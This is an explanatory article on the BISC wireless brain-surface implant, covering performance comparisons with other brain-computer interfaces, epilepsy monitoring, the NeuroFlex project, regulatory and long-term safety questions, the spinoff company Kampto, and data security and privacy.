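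Surface electrodes have also produced speech. In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (2023), Metzger and colleagues placed 253 electrodes on the cortex of a woman who could not speak after a stroke. Their system produced 78 words a minute and got about a quarter of them wrong. This is the best evidence that a chip like BISC could one day help someone talk, but the study's electrodes covered a much larger area than BISC's array.

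None of these results depended on thousands of channels. Neuralink's first user set a cursor-control record in 2024 with only about 15 per cent of his electrodes working, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on ElonX, another fan site. Many of the implant's threads had come loose from his cortex. The working electrodes would have provided roughly 150 channels, which suggests that signal type, electrode position and decoder quality can matter more than channel count.

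### Which bit rates are comparable?

Companies and researchers often summarise performance in bits a second, but the unit can describe different things. BISC's radio sends 108 million bits of data a second, from which the grating decoder extracted 45 bits a second of information about what the monkey saw. Most of the transmitted data is therefore noise, repetition or brain activity unrelated to the gratings.

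Paradromics' benchmark is the closest comparison for BISC's 45. In *SONIC*, a 2025 preprint, the company's researchers played tones to sheep with Connexus implants in the auditory cortex, the area that processes sound. A convolutional neural network identified the tones from the brain activity. The information rate was over 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and over 100 bits a second with a delay of 11 milliseconds.

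| Bits a second | Implant | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 | Paradromics Connexus | Identify tones that a sheep hears |
| 45 | BISC | Identify gratings that a monkey sees |
| 9.5 | Neuralink | Let a person control a cursor |
| Over 0.8 at best | 128-electrode surface implant | Let a person select squares |

The SONIC and BISC results are roughly comparable because both measure how much an implant can reveal about what an animal sees or hears. Connexus did better on speed and delay, since BISC's decoder needed 200 milliseconds of data for each grating. But the tests used different species, senses and stimuli. The grating test's design also capped BISC at 103 bits a second, so even a perfect implant couldn't have matched Connexus's score. A fair comparison would test both implants on the same task in the same species.

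The two human results can be compared with each other, but not with the animal results. In both human cases, a person had to choose and carry out an action, whereas a sheep hearing tones and the monkey watching gratings weren't sending a message.

Paradromics blurs this distinction in its publicity. Its *Think Fast* describes Connexus as over 20 times faster than Neuralink's first results. That ratio matches 200 bits per second divided by the 9.5 of Neuralink's first user, which would mean comparing a sheep listening to tones with a man moving a cursor. Elsewhere, Paradromics is more careful and warns that performance on SONIC "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

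The company's figures for rival technologies need the same care. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of about 10 bits a second for surface electrodes and about 1 for electrodes in blood vessels. BISC's rate of 45 bits a second suggests that 10 is too low a limit for surface recording when the task is to identify a stimulus, although it may be realistic for a person controlling a device.

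### Needles, a surface chip or many small chips

Penetrating electrodes record individual neurons, and people have already used them to speak, type and control cursors. But critics usually object that they damage tissue and lose signal over time. Yan and colleagues note that the electrodes also disrupt the blood–brain barrier, which controls what passes from the blood into the brain.

Recent evidence weakens the lifespan part of this objection. In October 2026, Paradromics reported more than four years of stable recording and decoding in two sheep. That is a small sample, and Paradromics makes the electrodes, but BISC has much less evidence of longevity because its longest published recordings end after 64 days.

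Penetrating implants also differ in how they fail. Neuralink's threads connect to a disc fixed in the skull, so movement of the brain can pull on them. Connexus's module rests on the brain and can move with it. In a short test during epilepsy surgery in 2025, surgeons inserted and removed a module within 10 minutes without harming the patient, according to Paradromics. That test makes BISC's ten-minute replacement less unusual, although the BISC chip had been in the monkey for months, and scar tissue could have made it harder to remove.

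A surface chip doesn't have to pierce the cortex. This matters most for people who might need several replacements over their lifetime, or whose symptoms don't justify the risk of injuring healthy tissue. However, each channel mixes the activity of many neurons. BISC's approach looks very attractive for tasks where that mixture contains enough information, but adding more surface electrodes may never be enough for tasks that depend on telling neighbouring neurons apart.

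A third approach is to scatter many tiny chips over the brain, as the Brown University group proposed to DARPA in 2017. By 2021, the group had used 48 chips, each about the size of a grain of salt, to record from a rat's brain. Scattered chips can cover areas of the cortex that are too far apart for a single 12-millimetre chip to span. If one chip fails, the others can keep working.

But each small chip needs its own power coil and radio, and has little room for either. All the chips have to share the airwaves, and a surgeon may have to place and later find dozens of them. A single chip avoids these problems, and all its electrodes can share one converter, controller and antenna. It also keeps every electrode at a known, fixed distance from its neighbours, which makes it easier to map activity in fine detail.

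BISC could adopt features of both alternatives. The team suggests tiling several chips over the brain, although the relay station would first have to work with more than one chip at a time. It also proposes flexible polyimide extensions to connect the chip's electronics to penetrating electrodes or a larger surface grid. Either extension would bring back some of the separate connections that the single-chip design eliminated, and penetrating electrodes would also make the implant harder to replace.

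## From animal tests to patients

In December 2025, Columbia Engineering said that studies of short recordings during human brain surgery were "underway". A year later, there appear to be no public results showing how well BISC records from a human brain. The announcement doesn't give the number of patients or the date of a first operation, and the *Nature Electronics* article covers only animals. US law doesn't require researchers to register small feasibility studies of medical devices, so operations could be taking place without a public record.

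Intraoperative studies test electrodes during brain surgery that the patient already needs. The surgeon lays the electrodes on the exposed brain, records for a few minutes and removes them before closing the skull. Mayo Clinic's *A Study of a New Recording Electrode to Record Brain Activity* describes a study of an electrode other than BISC, in which surgeons record from tissue that they are about to remove to treat epilepsy. Damage to that tissue would do the patient little harm, and researchers could examine it afterwards.

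Other groups have also tested brain interfaces in patients. Precision Neuroscience first mapped brain activity with its thin film during three operations, according to MedTech Dive. Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients* reports that, after only four minutes of training data, the company's system could detect with nearly 80 per cent accuracy when a person was trying to speak. Detecting an attempt to speak is easier than working out which words the person meant. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *To Advance Precision Surgery, Investigators Test New Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) describes a temporary interface in four patients, which let researchers try new decoding methods without a permanent implant.

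A few such operations could show whether BISC works amid the electrical noise of an operating theatre and whether its closely spaced electrodes add anything in human cortex. They would show little about how the chip performs under a closed skull, with the headstage on the skin, or how the brain reacts to it over several weeks.

### Why epilepsy comes first

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a third of people with epilepsy, according to Columbia BiomedX's *NeuroMembrane*, a summary of an earlier project by Brett Youngerman and Ken Shepard. Some of these people can have surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures begin, called the seizure onset zone. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* explains that the surgery's success depends largely on locating this zone accurately.

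When scalp recordings and scans can't locate the source of a patient's seizures, surgeons may place ECoG electrodes under the dura. The patient then stays in hospital for days or weeks, with wires running through the skin, while doctors wait for seizures. Doctors can also stimulate the cortex through the electrodes to find areas that control speech or movement, which the surgeon must avoid. *NeuroFlex*, a grant summary from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, describes the usual arrays as costly, with fewer than 64 electrodes, each about a millimetre or more across.

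Epilepsy is a practical first use for BISC because the patients already need electrodes on the brain, and the electrodes come out when monitoring ends. A person with paralysis would need an implant that lasts for years, and might have no other reason to undergo brain surgery.

A wireless implant could remove one route for infection and perhaps let patients leave hospital during monitoring. But the published chip has no battery, so it stops recording if the headstage slips. Violent movement during a seizure could dislodge the headstage just when doctors most need the recording.

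Better electrodes would also solve only part of the problem. NIH's *Advancing Epilepsy Diagnosis with Flexible, High-Resolution Thin-Film Electrodes*, a summary of another group's project, reports that more than a million Americans have uncontrolled seizures that start in one part of the brain. It attributes failed operations partly to the biology of the disease and to seizure sources that overlap with essential cortex. When they overlap, a surgeon may be unable to remove the tissue safely even after locating the source exactly.

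### Discharges that standard electrodes miss

Between seizures, an epileptic brain often produces brief abnormal bursts called interictal epileptiform discharges. Some are small enough to fall between standard electrode contacts, which are typically 10 millimetres apart. The centre of a square of four contacts is 7.1 millimetres from each, so a discharge there with a radius of 4 millimetres wouldn't reach any of them.

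*Mapping intraoperative interictal epileptiform discharges using high-resolution, thin-film cortical arrays* (Barth, Rachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from seven patients during epilepsy surgery, made with contacts 0.76 to 1.72 millimetres apart. In five patients, the discharges were concentrated in areas less than a centimetre across, and 40 per cent of all the discharges stayed within a 4-millimetre radius. The team also used the recordings to simulate a standard array. It missed 39 per cent of the discharges on average, but this ranged from 4 to 97 per cent between patients, so a denser array might help some patients greatly and others hardly at all.

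In earlier work, Catherine Schevon, a neurologist at Columbia, and colleagues used 96-electrode arrays to detect tiny discharges in patches of cortex about 200 micrometres across, according to *Bridging the Gap*, a review of dense electrode arrays. Sun, Barth and colleagues (2022) recorded from nine patients with epilepsy to look for microseizures, which are seizure-like events in very small areas. In *Intraoperative microseizure detection using a high-density micro-electrocorticography electrode array*, they concluded that an array needs both dense contacts and wide coverage to capture these events.

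BISC's published array is dense enough but covers too small an area. It measures about 50 square millimetres, the area of a circle with a 4-millimetre radius. One of the small discharges reported by Barth and colleagues could fill the whole array or miss it entirely, depending on where the surgeon placed it. Their arrays covered 144 to 1,596 square millimetres, roughly 3 to 32 times as much.

BISC's high sampling rate could help doctors identify the tissue that causes seizures. High-frequency oscillations, brief bursts at 80 to 500 hertz, may be a sign of that tissue. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* notes that existing long-term implants take at most 256 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 128 hertz. BISC takes at least 8,475. However, its filters weaken activity below about 4 hertz, which doctors also look for in these recordings.

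Finding more discharges may not improve the results of surgery. Sun and colleagues note that 30 to 70 per cent of patients still have seizures after an operation. To show that dense arrays reduce this share, researchers would need to compare patients whose surgeons used the extra detail with those whose surgeons didn't.

### NeuroFlex

The planned human version of the technology has a different electrode layout. In September 2025, Columbia Neurosurgery's *Congratulations to Dr. Brett Youngerman on NIH UG3–UH3 Award* announced funding for NeuroFlex, a wireless system for monitoring epilepsy. Youngerman leads the project with Schevon and Shepard. The grant provided $953,287 for fiscal year 2025.

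NeuroFlex uses a chip of the same size that came out of the same DARPA programme as BISC. Instead of recording through electrodes on the chip itself, it would connect the chip to flexible polyimide arrays:

| | Published BISC chip | NeuroFlex plan |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 65,536, of which 1,024 can record at once | Up to 1,024 per implant |
| Position of electrodes | On the chip | On extension arrays |
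| Where they record | Surface of the cortex | Surface or deeper tissue |
| Thickness of silicon | About 25 micrometres | Less than 20 micrometres |
| Implants per relay station | One at a time | One or more |

This design gives up BISC's very close spacing to cover a larger area. A 32 by 32 grid with contacts a millimetre apart, for example, would cover about 10 square centimetres, 20 times the area of BISC's array, and still be dense enough for the kind of mapping Barth and colleagues did. Depth electrodes could also reach seizure sources that a surface chip can't.

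The drawback is that each extension needs many electrical joints, all of which have to stay dry inside the head. Jung and colleagues suggest making the joints with tiny solder bumps, bonding by heat and ultrasound, or a film that conducts in only one direction. The published animal experiments tested neither the joints nor the extensions.

The project has two phases. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* call for implantable devices describes this type of grant as a phased cooperative agreement, and researchers normally have to meet agreed milestones before the second phase begins. According to NINDS, the plan is as follows:

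1. **Engineering and animal tests.** The team will improve the relay station, the surgery and the software. In pigs, it will record seizures triggered by drugs, test stimulation and check safety. It will then carry out accelerated-ageing tests and run the device for prolonged periods in a second kind of animal, and approach the FDA about permission for human trials.
2. **Human tests.** The team will first record and stimulate during surgery. If that works, it will implant the system in patients for less than 30 days to monitor epilepsy.

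The first phase addresses some of the largest gaps in the published evidence on BISC, including how long the seal lasts and what happens when the chip runs for long periods. The stimulation tests are also important because BISC's generator can supply at most 1.02 milliamperes, while surgeons often need several milliamperes to map speech or movement with standard electrodes.

Under the plan, human recordings come after the animal work, but Columbia Engineering described human studies as under way just over two months after the award. These may be separate studies using the original chip, but neither announcement explains the discrepancy.

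### The steps to approval

In the United States, a study of an unapproved device that could seriously harm patients needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board, even for a first human test in which surgeons remove the device within minutes. An ethics board can approve some lower-risk studies without an FDA application. Innovations Report's *Breakthrough brain recording device* reports that the FDA approved a trial that uses a dense grid from the University of California San Diego during surgery. Like Columbia, UC San Diego hopes to follow with a wireless version for up to 30 days of epilepsy monitoring.

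Selling a device for short-term use requires a further step, usually clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Precision's 2025 clearance for up to 30 days of use is the closest precedent for BISC, but it may not help much with the hardest questions. Precision's film sends signals along wires to electronics outside the head, whereas BISC puts a powered radio on the brain and gives off 64 milliwatts of heat there. The FDA might decide that no existing device is similar enough and require a separate review for new types of device.

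A permanent implant would normally need a pivotal trial to show that its benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence BISC needs grows with the time it spends in the head:

| Question | Minutes during surgery | Up to 30 days | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Leakage tests on sterilised chips | Soak tests with the chip switched on | Ageing tests, plus examination of chips from long-term animals |
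| Heating | Temperature of living cortex at full power | The same over days, including with a misplaced headstage | Effects of daily use, and a reliable automatic shutdown |
| Infection | Proof of sterility and no harmful gas residue | Infection rate compared with wired electrodes | Infection rate over years and after replacements |
| Removal | Proof that the chip comes out whole | Removal from healing tissue | Removal from scar tissue without injury |
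| Stimulation | Safe limits, if surgeons stimulate | Tissue checks after repeated pulses, and risk of causing seizures | Long-term effects on tissue and electrodes |

Small studies can't settle the question of infection. If none of *n* patients gets an infection, the true risk could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of the first 10 patients had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as about 26 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), which surgeons would not accept. If none of 100 patients had one, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent.

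Existing limits on stimulation also don't transfer easily to such small electrodes. The four electrodes of one BISC pixel have a combined area of 784 square micrometres. At the pixel's rough upper limit of 4.3 nanocoulombs per phase, the charge density would be:

4.3 nanocoulombs ÷ 784 square micrometres ≈ 550 microcoulombs per square centimetre

In deep brain stimulation, which uses much larger electrodes, doctors commonly keep the charge density below 30. Small electrodes can often exceed that limit safely because they deliver so little total charge, but the team would have to test this in animals. The team could also keep the density down by using more pixels or weaker pulses.

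### Following patients for years

In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (October 2026), Tu reviews the safety evidence for implants in the cortex, on its surface and in the brain's blood vessels. The studies report neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, side effects of stimulation, changes in the devices' materials and the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on. The groups of participants are small and sometimes overlap, and few researchers have examined implants after removal. Tu concludes that none of the three approaches should count as generally safe.

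This weakens a common argument for BISC. A surface chip avoids the injury of piercing the cortex, but implanting it still involves opening the skull and dura, and the chip brings its own risks from heat and leakage. The stable maps from one monkey's visual cortex can't resolve these concerns, since Tu also argues that no single test can establish long-term safety.

Tu proposes following each patient from before surgery until the implant is no longer in use. Doctors would collect the same small set of facts for every kind of implant, plus others specific to its design, and investigate when something changed. For BISC, the design-specific checks could include the voltage at the chip's rectifier, the noise on each channel and the number of saturated channels. A gradual change in any of these might be an early sign of a leak or a growing capsule. Tu acknowledges that the scheme needs testing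 at several hospitals before it can guide regulation.

Doctors would also need to scan patients when a problem arose, but the main text of the *Nature Electronics* article reports no test of whether a person with BISC could safely have an MRI. The scanner's radio pulses can heat metal and drive currents in coils, and BISC contains a power coil. The lack of testing is important for people with epilepsy, who often need MRI scans.

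*Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, by Alexander, says the priority for companies that have reached pivotal trials is long-term evidence that their devices are safe, effective and useful in everyday life. BISC's developers are several steps behind those companies, and if they switch from chip-mounted electrodes to extension arrays, they will need to repeat much of the safety testing.

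### Kampto Neurotech

Kampto Neurotech, based in Troy, New York, is commercialising BISC. The Columbia and Stanford teams launched the company, with Nanyu Zeng as founder. Columbia holds a US patent on the technology, issued on 4 April 2023, and has licensed it exclusively to Kampto.

Kampto's first product is a version of the chip for animal research, which doesn't need the FDA's approval for medical use. Sales to other laboratories could bring in money and, more importantly, show whether BISC works as well for people who didn't design it. In December 2025, the company was still raising funds for human use. *Columbia University Spinoff Raises Stakes in BCI Market* (Cavuoto, 2026) reported the same a month later, without giving an amount. It also reported a $252 million investment in Merge Labs, another BCI company, which indicates the competition for money and staff.

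Zeng declares a position at Kampto as a competing interest in the *Nature Electronics* article. Zeng helped conceive the project, design the chip, run the bench tests and animal experiments, and write the article. Zeng is not listed among those who analysed the animal data, which is some protection against bias, and the team has released its recordings and scripts. The other authors declare no competing interests, although the Columbia and Stanford teams launched the company. Researchers can help start a company without owning part of it.

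The interest is more of a concern in the publicity than in the measurements. In Columbia Engineering's press release, Zeng claims that BISC exceeds competing devices "by many orders of magnitude". That is roughly true of its volumetric efficiency, but not of its number of simultaneous channels, its decoding results or its use in people, where it has no published results.

Patients would also depend on Kampto, or whoever took over the technology, for as long as they used the implant, because BISC can't work without its headstage and software. If the company closed and nobody maintained the headstage and software, a working chip would become useless, and patients could lose the kind of function that Tu describes.

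### Who could read the signals?

The main text of the *Nature Electronics* article describes error correction on BISC's radio link but no encryption. Error correction doesn't keep data private, so someone who knew the packet format and could detect the radio bursts could read the raw recordings. An eavesdropper would probably need to be close, because the signal is weak and the link covers only centimetres, but the main text reports no test of how far away a sensitive antenna could pick up the signal.

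False commands could be more dangerous than eavesdropping, because one of the chip's instructions starts stimulation. The paper's main text doesn't describe a way to check that a command comes from the patient's own relay station. A medical version would need one, along with limits on stimulation that no command could override. The chip's controller is a fixed circuit that doesn't run software, so engineers would have to build these protections into the silicon before surgery.

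The connection from the relay station to a computer is easier to protect because the station's processor module runs Linux, which supports standard encryption, and engineers can update the module without surgery.

Some of BISC's engineers have explored a more unusual approach. Eichler, Seyoum and colleagues, in *MindCrypt*, used brain signals to generate the random numbers that encryption keys require. Their design would run on a chip in the relay station. For each voltage reading, it works as follows:

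1. Discard the reading if it is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average.
2. Subtract the average and multiply the result by 128.
3. Take the whole-number part and keep its last 12 binary digits.
4. Add up the digits. An odd total gives a 1 and an even total gives a 0.

The smallest digits of a recording are mostly noise, so they are hard to predict and can be used to generate random numbers. The team tested this method on 78 million readings from a public set of monkey recordings, and the results passed a standard set of randomness tests. A prototype produced random numbers 376 times as fast as the usual Linux tools on the same processor.

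*MindCrypt* doesn't secure BISC's own radio link, which is unencrypted, and this could undermine the method. The keys would be safe only if the readings used to make them stayed secret, because anyone who intercepted the raw recording or later obtained a saved copy could follow the same four steps and work out the keys. Statistical tests can't detect this weakness, because a sequence can look random and still be known to an attacker.

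Stolen recordings pose a modest privacy risk today. BISC's decoders worked on the animals they were trained on, in tightly controlled tasks, and the results don't suggest that a thief could read a person's private thoughts. A recording from someone with epilepsy could still reveal medical information, such as when seizures occur. A future decoder might also extract information from stored raw data that nobody can extract now, including information the patient never agreed to share. Saving only the data doctors need would reduce that risk.

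Some US states have begun to regulate neural data. Colorado's privacy law has treated it as sensitive personal information since 2024, and California's has done so since 2025. Naveen (2026), in *Neurotech Notables #57*, reported a new neural data law in Vermont in June 2026. The Colorado and California laws exempt much of the data collected in medical care and clinical trials, which other rules already cover, so they would have little effect on the first BISC patients. They would matter more if a company sold the implant and collected recordings from people at home.
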